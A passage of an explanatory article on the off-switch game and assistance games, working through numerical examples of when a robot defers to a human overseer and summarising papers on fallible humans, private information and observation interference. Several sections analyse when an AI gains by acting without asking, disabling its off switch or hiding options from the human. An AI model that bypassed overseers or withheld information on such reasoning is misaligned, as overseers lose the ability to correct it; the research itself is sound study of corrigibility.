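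The same calculation works for any distribution if the error rate is constant. Mistakes cost e × E|U|, where |U| is the size of the stakes regardless of sign. If the robot would otherwise act, it does better to wait only while

**e < (expected harm from bad cases)/E|U|**

In the example this is 4/12. A robot that is 99% sure of its action gains by waiting for the human only if her error rate is below about 2%, because she can prevent so little expected harm. No robot in this game gains by waiting for someone who is wrong more than half the time.

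Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a problem with its driving or respond sensibly to one. The concern is the toddler's judgement, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

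At the extreme, the robot has no doubt at all. If it is certain that U is 10, waiting is worth 10π and acting is worth 10, so Δ is −10(1 − π). If it is certain that U is −20, waiting is worth −20π and switching off is worth 0, so Δ is −20π. In general, the incentive for a robot that is certain of U is

- −U(1 − π) when U is zero or more;
- Uπ when U is negative.

(These two cases are swapped in the paper. As printed, neither expression could be negative, which would contradict the result they are meant to prove.) When U isn't zero, both expressions are negative unless the human is sure to give the right answer. A robot that is certain of U is therefore at best indifferent about waiting for the human, and even a 1% chance of human error makes it decide alone.

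*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) illustrates the same point by simulating a robot that has to learn what the human wants. For each of 1,000 randomly generated utility functions, the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. One version of the robot kept only its best estimate of the utility function, and it never deferred. Versions that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was did defer when the uncertainty was large enough. A robot with only a point estimate has the same incentives as one that is certain what the human wants, even if 30 noisy comparisons are poor grounds for certainty. The paper concludes that designers should avoid models that give only point estimates.

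### False alarms and missed dangers

A single error rate hides a difference between two kinds of mistake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the robot have any beliefs about U and let the human's reliability differ between good and bad actions. From their set-up it follows that acting beats waiting when

**P(good) × P(she stops it if good) × (average benefit if good) > P(bad) × P(she stops it if bad) × (average harm if bad)**

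The left side is the value she loses by stopping good actions, and the right side is the harm she prevents by stopping bad ones.

If the overseer never stops a good action, the left side is zero, so acting is never strictly better than waiting, however many bad actions she misses. If she approves everything, both are worth 4. If she catches every bad action but also stops some good ones, the robot in the example does better alone once she stops more than half of the good actions. A robot that is inclined to act gains from bypassing her only because she stops some good actions. This suggests that an overseer who presses the switch too readily gives such a robot more reason to bypass her than one who presses it too rarely, although the second may be more dangerous to rely on.

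Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken human as a rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since people who make mistakes aren't trying to harm themselves. But when there are only two options, every mistake means choosing the worse one, so this representation doesn't change the calculations.

The claim that five numbers determine the robot's choice has a more serious limitation. The numbers are the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. They are enough only if her error rate doesn't vary with the action's value within either group. Suppose good actions are worth either 1 or 19, equally often, so that they average 10. If she wrongly stops a quarter of good actions regardless of their value, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2. If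 she wrongly stops the same number of good actions but only ones worth 1, the five numbers are unchanged but the expected loss is only 0.2.

People presumably do make more mistakes when little is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into their own model of error. They let the human allow an action with probability

**π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))**

where β measures how noisy her decisions are. With β = 10, she allows the action worth +10 about 73% of the time and the action worth −20 about 12% of the time. Waiting for her is worth about 5.4, so the robot defers. With β = 20, the figures are 62% and 27%, waiting is worth about 3.9, and the robot acts.

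Some apparent mistakes come from how the robot asks the question. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between two options she can't rank. She may answer at random and reverse her choice the next time. In the off-switch game, a robot that treats such reversals as a sign of unreliability will overestimate her error rate and defer to her less than it should. They propose letting her say that the options are incomparable.

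### The formula for normal beliefs

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait splits into two parts:

**Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)**

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises. Its average measures how responsive she is to that value. A correction is a human decision that overrides what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so pressing the switch is a correction. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so letting the action proceed is a correction.

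The formula comes from a property of the normal distribution:

**E[Uπ(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]**

When μ is positive, subtracting μ, the value of acting, leaves −μ × (1 − E[π(U)]) plus the second term. Here, 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the human presses the off switch. When μ is negative, the calculation is the same except that the value to subtract is 0.

The |μ| term is what the robot would lose by waiting if the human's corrections were unrelated to U, as in the coin example. The σ² term is what it gains because her corrections depend on U. If she were on average *less* willing to allow better actions, the σ² term would be negative and waiting could never be optimal.

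To see how the two parts trade off, suppose the belief about U is normal, with the running example's mean of 4 and standard deviation of 12. Suppose also that the human estimates U with a normally distributed error and allows the action if her estimate is positive.

| Standard deviation of her error | Gain from her responsiveness | Loss from corrections | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
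| 5 | 4.21 | 1.52 | 2.70 |
| 16 | 2.82 | 1.68 | 1.13 |
| 35 | 1.54 | 1.83 | −0.28 |

The robot does better alone only when the standard deviation of the human's error exceeds about 29, roughly 2.4 times that of the robot's own belief. The threshold is this high partly because she rarely misjudges the actions that matter most. A human can also be unresponsive without much noise if she presses the switch almost every time, because her decision then hardly depends on U.

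### How uncertain should the robot be?

Because the variance σ² is a multiplier in the formula, making the robot more uncertain can make it more deferential, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this can also make it less useful. They imagine a designer who programs a robot for a customer she has not met. The designer knows how preferences vary among customers, and the robot will receive a noisy signal of what this customer wants. If she programs the robot to treat the signal as less reliable than it is, the robot stays more uncertain and has a stronger incentive to wait, but it also makes worse use of the signal. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified.

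The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because the customer can reject every bad proposal but can't make the robot propose the good one. Suppose one of two actions is worth +10 to her and the other −10, and the signal picks out the good one 90% of the time. If the robot proposes the action the signal points to, a rational customer accepts the 90% of proposals that are good, so waiting is worth 9. Acting without her would be worth 8, so the incentive to wait is only 1. A robot that ignores the signal has an incentive of 5, but it proposes the good action only half the time, so it is worth 5 to her. With ten actions, of which only one is good, the robot that uses the signal is still worth 9, while the one that ignores it is worth 1.

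Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that it will be harder to create incentives for oversight as an AI system's decisions become more complex. They recommend that the robot's uncertainty match the evidence, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Deference therefore depends on a reliable human and good calibration, and even a well-calibrated robot will have only a weak incentive to wait for the human's decision when its evidence is strong.

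### The price of asking

In the original game, the robot can ask the human without penalty. If asking reduces the payoff by k, waiting for her answer in the running example is worth 8 − 12e − k. The robot then asks a rational human only if k is below 4, and one who errs 20% of the time only if k is below 1.6.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) argues that asking a human for approval always has drawbacks, because the human needs time and effort to judge the proposal and the robot has to stand idle meanwhile. It describes a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. This robot would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. It would do best to sometimes act without asking, even when it is not quite sure that the action is good.

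People find long plans hard to judge, so Freedman and Gleave suggest that the robot could reduce human error by asking about small, simple actions instead. But this puts a greater burden on the human, since a plan with a hundred steps then needs a hundred approvals. Small actions aren't always easy to judge either. A commenter on their post gives the example of asking someone to approve individual bits that an AI sends over an internet connection.

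A model can lower the average penalty for asking the human by counting her attention only when she uses it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an AI incurs one penalty for asking and a second only if the human then chooses to oversee the action rather than trust it. If she oversees one request in ten, the average penalty per request is the first penalty plus a tenth of the second. However, asking gives the AI no protection against its own mistakes when she approves the action on trust.

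Benavoli and colleagues add a communication cost to their version of the game and find that a robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. This is expected, because without that cost such a robot is merely indifferent about waiting. They describe the result as the robot disabling its off switch, and advise people who value the switch not to penalise communication.

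That description is stronger than the calculation supports. The original game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as a single move, but a robot could do the first without the second. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 5, so that the robot in the running example acts without asking. If a rational human notices and reaches for the switch, her press still shows that the action is bad, and blocking her would still lower the robot's payoff by 20. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch, even though it has a reason not to interrupt her with a question. Freedman and Gleave likewise describe a robot that sometimes acts without asking but still shuts off when told to, and they suggest that corrigibility may fail gracefully in such cases. This is reassuring only if the human has time to notice, which a fast or irreversible action might not allow.

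### Other ways to learn

In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. Clark's conditions for the result include the lack of such a source, calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions are sufficiently rational.

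Another source of information matters only if the human makes mistakes or if consulting her lowers the payoff. Waiting for a rational human is worth 8 in the running example, and more information could not improve on that, because she already stops every bad action and allows every good one. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8. If a robot could find out the sign of U from her past purchases, and doing so reduced its payoff by 0.5, it would get 7.5 without her. It would then have a reason to bypass her even though her error rate is far below the one-third threshold. As robots get better at using other evidence to predict what people want, the human has to be more reliable for waiting to remain the best choice.

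### Deferring is not the same as learning

Neth accepts the theorem about rational humans but doubts the comparison with the value of information. His main example adapts one from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game". An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Waiting for Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if she always answers correctly.

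Suppose instead that her answer is misleading with probability ε. Waiting is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. In Russell's original version, the value lies between −40 and 60. Booking is worth 10, waiting is worth 18, and Rob would defer up to an error rate of about 31%. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops deferring once he is confident enough.

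Alice's answer may mislead Rob because he mishears "yes" as "no", or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Neth adds that people sometimes mislead for strategic reasons. Benavoli and colleagues prove that honesty is always Alice's best policy in a version of their game without random errors, because the robot shares her goals. If she knows that it does, she has one less motive to lie, but random errors and self-deception can still mislead the robot. Neth also doubts that designers could solve the problem by making robots assume that people are always truthful. Such a robot would be bad at many useful tasks, including games such as Diplomacy, in which players routinely deceive each other.

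Rob satisfies all of Good's assumptions in this example, so he should never prefer to avoid information. Neth's explanation is that deferring gives Rob information but also commits him to doing what Alice says, and Good's theorem covers only the information.

In the running example, suppose the human errs 40% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth 8 − 4.8 = 3.2, which is less than the 4 from acting at once. If the robot could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would still expect about 1.8 from the action after she said "stop", so it would go ahead whatever she said and expect 4, the same as if it had not listened. If she were wrong every time, her answers would be perfectly informative. A robot that did the opposite of what she said would get 8, while one that deferred to her would get −4.

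Both ways of consulting the overseer lead to the same threshold, an error rate of one third. Below it, the robot expects the action to be bad once she has said "stop", so it would obey her even if it were free not to. Above it, the robot would not obey her and has no reason to promise that it will. The value-of-information argument can therefore show that a robot will listen to its overseer, but the robot will obey her only if her objection is strong enough evidence to convince it that the action is bad.

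### Robots that avoid information

Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Neth argues that real AI agents may not meet either condition. Designers may want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify a single number. Both kinds of agent sometimes prefer not to receive free information. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, so an advanced agent would have reason to suspect that it might update incorrectly. However slight this suspicion is, there are some situations in which the agent expects to do better without the information.

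In the basic game, these points are weaker than Neth's hotel example. If the human is perfectly rational and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off for every possible value of U. A cautious agent therefore has no reason to avoid waiting, and neither does an agent with imprecise probabilities. How the robot updates its beliefs doesn't matter either, because it has nothing left to decide after the human answers.

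The robot's attitude to risk matters more when the human can make mistakes. If she errs 5% of the time, a robot that cares only about the worst possible outcome will switch itself off without asking her. Waiting for her decision could lose 20 if she wrongly approves a bad action, whereas switching off guarantees 0. Switching off is safer than acting without her, but it removes her influence over the decision and gives up an expected gain of 7.4.

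### Whether the robot should defer

One reply to Neth is that a robot should sometimes ignore an unreliable human, as the toddler example suggests. Neth agrees that Rob acts rationally given its beliefs, and that this seems acceptable if its initial beliefs are reasonable. He worries more about a robot with strange beliefs and a bigger project. In an example he takes from Russell, a robot plans to stop climate change in a way that would permanently turn the sky orange. It is confident that people would want this and thinks they might give a misleading answer, so it goes ahead without asking.

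Neth argues that even if robots deferred in almost every case, the exceptions would matter, because a single one could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. He also sees no good reason to think that exceptions would be rare, because people often send misleading signals about what they want. His examples don't establish how common exceptions would be, since that depends on how confident robots are and how reliable their overseers are. But the burden of proof does seem to fall on anyone who guarantees that robots will defer.

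The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify the right reward function. A robot with the wrong idea of what people want would still let them stop it. If the human is perfectly rational, this holds for any prior that leaves the robot in some doubt about the sign of U, but if the human is fallible, it depends on the prior. Suppose the action in the running example is good with probability 0.8, but the robot's prior puts it at 0.99. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot expects 9.7 from acting and 8.9 from waiting, so it acts. Under the true probabilities, acting is worth 4 and waiting 6.8. Neth thinks that specifying the right prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward function.

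## Off-switch games with private information

In the off-switch game, the robot is guaranteed to defer to a perfectly rational human only if she knows everything relevant to the value of its action. In practice, a robot may have sensors she lacks or have read code she hasn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this requirement in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They point out that the shutdown problem is most worrying for powerful AI systems, which are also the most likely to have private information.

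### Two observations and one payoff

The game has one round. Chance selects a state S, which can include facts about the world as well as the human's preferences. The human and the AI assistant each receive an observation that depends on the state, and neither sees the other's. They then have the same moves as in the original game. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not. In the examples below, u_o is always 0.

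The best joint policy is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff. Each player knows the other's policy, so when the assistant waits, the human can learn something about what it observed.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts this game, which it calls the most general variant of the off-switch game. The game is general in what each player can know, but it keeps the other assumptions that favour deference: the players share a payoff, the human is rational, and asking her does not reduce the payoff.

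### Deleting files

In Garber and colleagues' main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant gets the deletion code from another agent and checks it, so only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives these payoffs:

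| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer running version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, the human expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from letting it run, so she presses the switch. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it run. The average payoff is

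**(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1**

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human follows the same rule as before, and the average payoff is

**(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4**

This is the best joint policy, and no other pair of policies does as well.

When the assistant always asks, the human reasons correctly. Given what she knows, she is right to press the switch on version 1.0, but half the time this stops code worth 3. Thinking harder would not help her, because only the assistant has the fact she needs. Under the better policy, she knows any code the assistant asks about is modern, so her answer is always correct.

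Calculating the gain from blocking gives the same result. The human would stop legacy code only on version 1.0. That combination has probability 1/4 and the code is then worth 3, so the gain is 3/4, which is the difference between 7/4 and 1. Her decision to press the switch shows only that the action looks bad to someone who can't see the code, whereas in the original game it shows that the action is bad.

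As before, acting without asking and disabling the switch count as a single move. If the assistant ran legacy code unasked but left the switch working, a human who understood its policy could stop the code on version 2.0, and the average payoff would rise to 2. If she didn't realise that the assistant runs only legacy code unasked, she would stop it on version 1.0 instead, and the average would fall back to 1. An assistant with shared goals therefore gains from disabling the switch only if the human can't interpret what it is doing or can't react in time.

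### When one player knows at least as much

Garber and colleagues call a player's observation redundant if it gives no information about the state beyond what the other player's observation already gives. They prove two results:

- If the assistant's observation is redundant, there is a best joint policy in which it always waits.
- If the human's observation is redundant, there is a best joint policy in which it never waits.

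In either case, the better-informed player can decide alone, even without knowing the whole state. The first result covers the original off-switch game, because the human in that game knows everything the robot knows.

Communication can create either situation if the players can exchange messages before anyone acts, without lowering their payoff. If the assistant can tell the human whether the code is legacy or modern, it can always wait for her decision, and the average payoff is 2. If she can tell it which version she has, it can decide alone, and the average is also 2. The payoffs are equal, but only the first channel leaves the final decision with the human, so designers who want her to keep it have to choose that channel deliberately.

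### Changes that backfire

Giving either player more information, or more possible messages, never lowers the payoff of the best joint policy. Garber and colleagues show by counterexample that the assistant does not always defer more when the human learns more, or when the assistant itself learns less, though the two results about redundancy might suggest otherwise.

The first adds a version 1.1 to the file-deletion game. The assistant sees whether the code is type A or type B, and the six combinations of version and code type are equally likely.

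| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits under the best joint policy. She allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an average of 6/6 = 1. If she can see the full number, the assistant does better by running type A without asking and waiting only with type B. She then stops type B on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two, and the average rises to 8/6 = 4/3.

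The better-informed human can tell 1.0 from 1.1, and her best rule is to stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1. This is right for type B but wrong for type A, which helps on 1.0 and does harm on 1.1. If the assistant asked about both types, the average would be only 7/6. Her new information improves her decisions about type B but makes the assistant less willing to consult her about type A.

In the second counterexample, the assistant offers to fix the bugs in a human's code, though it sometimes introduces new ones. The human knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant knows how many bugs the code has.

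| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs asks in the first two cases. A novice says yes and an expert says no. When there are many bugs, it fixes them without asking, because both kinds of programmer benefit. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. The expert can't see the number of bugs either, so she has to give the same answer to every request, and she would say no to avoid the −4. Asking when there are some or many bugs would therefore lower the expert's payoff by an average of 0.5 and leave the novice's unchanged. With less information, the assistant asks one time in three instead of two in three, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

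A limited vocabulary can have a similar effect. In the next example, the assistant sees X, Y or Z, the human sees a number from 1 to 4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. (The payoffs as published produce a tie between two policies, so the table rescales them and raises the payoff for 3 and Z slightly to break it.)

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
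| 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the assistant can't send messages, the best it can do is always wait. The human allows the action only when she sees 4, and the average is 60/12 = 5. If the assistant has two possible messages, it uses one for X and the other for Y, so that she can also allow the action in the two cases worth 10. That leaves no message for Z. If Z shared a message with Y, she would allow the action when she saw 2 and stop it when she saw 3, which is the opposite of what is best for Z. The assistant therefore acts without asking when it sees Z, for an average of 79/12, or about 6.58, compared with 6.5 if it always waited. With a third message, always waiting is best again, and the average is about 6.92.

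In the published example, Z can be arbitrarily likely. Adding one message can then make the assistant switch from always waiting to almost never waiting, and adding another can reverse the change.

Limiting what the human can tell the assistant can also reduce deference. In the last example, when she can first send one of two messages, the assistant waits 40% of the time. Without the message, it waits only 20% of the time and otherwise switches itself off, because it can't tell when waiting is safe and her approval of the wrong action would lose 30. Her influence falls here because the assistant gives up on actions she would have approved, and the average payoff falls from 1.3 to 1.

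Garber and colleagues explain all four results the same way. New information or a new message lets the players take the action in sets of states they couldn't pick out before. The best of these sets may require the assistant to wait more or less often, and nothing in the game favours either.

Finding the best joint policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every large game. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a simpler human, who infers nothing from the assistant's choice to ask and decides only on her own observation. The examples with the extra version and with the bugs still hold for her, so they don't depend on people picking up subtle signals from an assistant's behaviour. It remains unclear how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

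### Questions as warnings

A human who notices when the AI asks can learn a good deal from it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a July 2026 preprint, Tong studies an AI whose question serves as a warning. The human privately knows her reward function, and the AI privately knows how good a fixed policy's proposed action is. The AI can carry out the proposal or ask, a choice that Tong takes from *The Oversight Game* (2025). If it asks, the human can trust the proposal or oversee it. In the simplest version, overseeing means choosing between the proposal and switching the AI off for that round. The game is a contextual bandit, so earlier actions don't affect the situation in each new round, but both players keep what they have learned.

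In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect a broken bracket, which the operator can't see from the floor. The bracket is broken with probability 0.3. To an operator who cares about safety, the grab is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. The robot assigns probability b to having this kind of operator. The other kind would never want to stop the grab.

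Let c_ask be the penalty for asking and c_ov the further penalty if the operator oversees. Tong proves that under the best joint policy the robot never asks about a safe grab, and asks about a dangerous one when

**b > c_ask/(840 − c_ov)**

With c_ask = 100 and c_ov = 0, the threshold is about 0.12, so a robot with b = 0.5 asks. The probability of a broken bracket does not appear in the condition because the robot already knows about the bracket when it decides.

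This works only if the operator treats the question as a warning. If she ignores what it implies, she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and trusts the robot. The robot then gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead and topples the stack. Based on her prior beliefs alone, she would intervene only if she put the probability of a broken bracket above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Below that, the harm happens even though the robot knows of a danger she would want to avoid and can ask her.

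Asking about every grab would not solve the problem, even if asking carried no penalty, because the operator would learn nothing about the bracket from being asked. She would let every grab proceed and get 49 on average. If the robot asks only when the bracket is broken, and she understands why it is asking, she stops the dangerous grabs and gets 0.7 × 430 = 301, so in this case asking less often gives her more useful control.

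Over several rounds, an operator who ignores warnings can still learn from accidents. A dangerous grab drops something nine times out of ten and a safe one never does, so she learns about the bracket from the first accident. The robot could also keep asking until she takes notice. Tong considers an operator who lets a question affect her beliefs only from the next round onwards. With this operator, if b exceeds the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor (about 0.13 for a factor of 0.9), a robot that asks about every dangerous grab does better than one that never asks. Tong does not work out the best policy over many rounds.

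Tong presents the original off-switch game as the special case with one round, an off switch as the only correction and a single possible reward function for the human. But a human with only one possible reward function has no private knowledge, and the original result depends on her having some. The special case would match the original game more closely if she had several possible reward functions, the AI had no private information and both penalties were zero.

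### Hiding information from the human

An assistant can also reduce human influence without touching the switch, by controlling what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask when an assistant that shares the human's goals would do this. An action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but would give her more information. Emmons et al. find three situations in which interference can be optimal.

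In the first, the assistant has private information that it can't simply pass on. A human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package and will install one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. If four versions are available and two are compatible, a blind choice from the full list succeeds half the time, while a choice from the shortened list always succeeds. Hiding versions is the best policy even though she plays optimally, and she can take the list at face value.

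Whether the assistant has withheld anything depends on what the human knows about its policy. If she knows that it hides exactly the incompatible versions, the short list tells her more than the full one would. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that every such game has a best joint policy without such interference. They also prove that single acts of interference are unnecessary if the assistant has no private information, or if it has a free and unlimited channel to the human. They doubt that the second condition often holds in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

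In the second situation, the assistant needs to learn the human's preferences. She is choosing between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing, and the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine. Her choice shows which kind she prefers, and the assistant uses this when it later schedules a job for her. The assistant has reason to alter the display if she picks whichever option looks best, but not if she can tell it what she wants. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still hold well-calibrated beliefs, although someone who took the display at face value would be misled.

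The third situation involves human error. A person has to choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so that its expected value is 4. Emmons and colleagues use the same model of error as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, here with β = 1, so she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the manual, she gets

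**½ × 0.731 × 1 + ½ × 0.999 × 7 ≈ 3.86**

With the summary, she gets 0.982 × 4 ≈ 3.93, so the assistant does better by showing it to her. The difference is small and depends on this model of error, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

They also simulated a human choosing among five products, some of which an AI assistant could hide from her. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes, one visible only to the human and the other visible to the assistant for some of the products. When she chose almost at random, the assistant's best strategy was to hide all but one product, which made the choice for her, even though it knew less than she did. When she was more reliable, hiding a few products helped, but hiding too many lost the benefit of what she knew. An assistant with no private information gained nothing by hiding products, and the gain grew with the number of products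 it had information about.

### Shared goals and conflicting goals

In all these games, the assistant has exactly the same goals as the human, and in many of them it raises her payoff by leaving her with less influence. So acting without permission does not by itself show that an AI's goals conflict with the human's. It isn't a sign of good intentions either, since an AI that only wanted to run as much code as possible would also run legacy code without asking.

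The decisions the AI makes without asking her are more revealing. In the file-deletion game, an assistant with shared goals never runs modern code unasked, because she would stop it only when the code was about to crash her computer. Running modern code unasked would lower the average payoff from 7/4 to 1/2. An overseer who later obtained a record of what the assistant had seen could check whether it had done this. She could also give it a free and reliable way to tell her everything it knows. Private information would then no longer give it a reason to bypass her, so if it still gained by bypassing her, there would have to be another reason, perhaps her own errors or a conflict of goals.

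A higher payoff in the model may also not be what the human wants overall, because the shared payoff may leave out some of her preferences, as Garber and colleagues caution. One of these could be a preference for being consulted. Under the best joint policy in the file-deletion game, the assistant acts without asking her half the time, and the average gain is 3/4. If each such action bothers her by more than 1.5 units of payoff, she is better off with an assistant that always asks.

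## Assistance games over many rounds

Most of the off-switch games above last a single round. When a robot works with the same person for longer, it can learn about what she wants from everything she does. The better it knows her wishes, the less it gains by deferring to her.

### Who knows what

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the standard model of this situation. Later work renamed it the assistance game, as *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes. The game has two players, a human and a robot, and runs as follows:

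1. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter θ, which fixes the human's reward function. Both players know the odds, but only she sees θ.
2. In each round, both players see the state of the world and each chooses an action.
3. Both then see what the other did and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
4. The state and the two actions determine the chances of each next state, and the players go on to another round.

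The robot can base its choices on past states and actions but not on past rewards, which could reveal θ. It therefore has to learn about θ from the human's actions. If she would be more likely to make coffee under one value of θ than under another, seeing her make coffee raises the probability of the first. The shared reward reflects only her preferences, so harm to other people matters to the robot only as far as it matters to her.

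Assistance games were originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goal from their behaviour, usually by assuming that they pursue it efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using these methods directly. First, a robot that copied the goal of someone who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it other useful things, such as where the spare beans are.

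An example with office supplies illustrates the second flaw. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every θ equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. If she works as though the robot weren't there, she makes two paperclips, as she would for any θ above 0.5. The robot's average estimate of θ rises to 0.75, so it makes 90 more paperclips, and the total value is 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign of a nearly even preference, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Compared with making two paperclips, she loses 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second.

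The shared payoff already gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither needs a separate reward. An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues also had an assistant inferring a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that only a model with a second player can represent the person's incentive to teach. Shah and colleagues (2020) use a broader definition in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. Emmons and colleagues point out that this definition also covers players who see only part of the world.

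Each player's best policy depends on the other's, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state, known as a partially observable MDP or POMDP. They also show that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation required and extended the method to humans who are not fully rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied assistance games to building in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version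 of the game. They judge an algorithm by how far its total reward falls short of what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned.

### What learning does to deference

In the running example of the off-switch game, an action is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is harmful. If the probability of harm is 0.2, the robot does better to wait for the human as long as she errs less than a third of the time. Suppose the robot then learns more about what she wants, and the probability of harm falls to 0.02. The expected harm is now 0.4 and the expected benefit 9.8, so waiting is better only if her error rate is below 0.4/(0.4 + 9.8), or about 4%.

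| Probability of harm | Value of acting alone | Gain from asking a perfect overseer | Error rate the robot tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.02 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 3.9% |
| 0.002 | 9.94 | 0.04 | 0.4% |

The human is as reliable as before, but her objections are now weaker evidence of harm. Suppose she errs 10% of the time. When the probability of harm is 0.2, the actions she tries to stop are worth −10.8 on average, so blocking her would lower the robot's payoff. At 0.02, most of the actions she tries to stop are good and their average value is +5.3, so blocking her would raise it. The gain from blocking her, B − A, has changed sign even though the robot's objective is still the same as hers.

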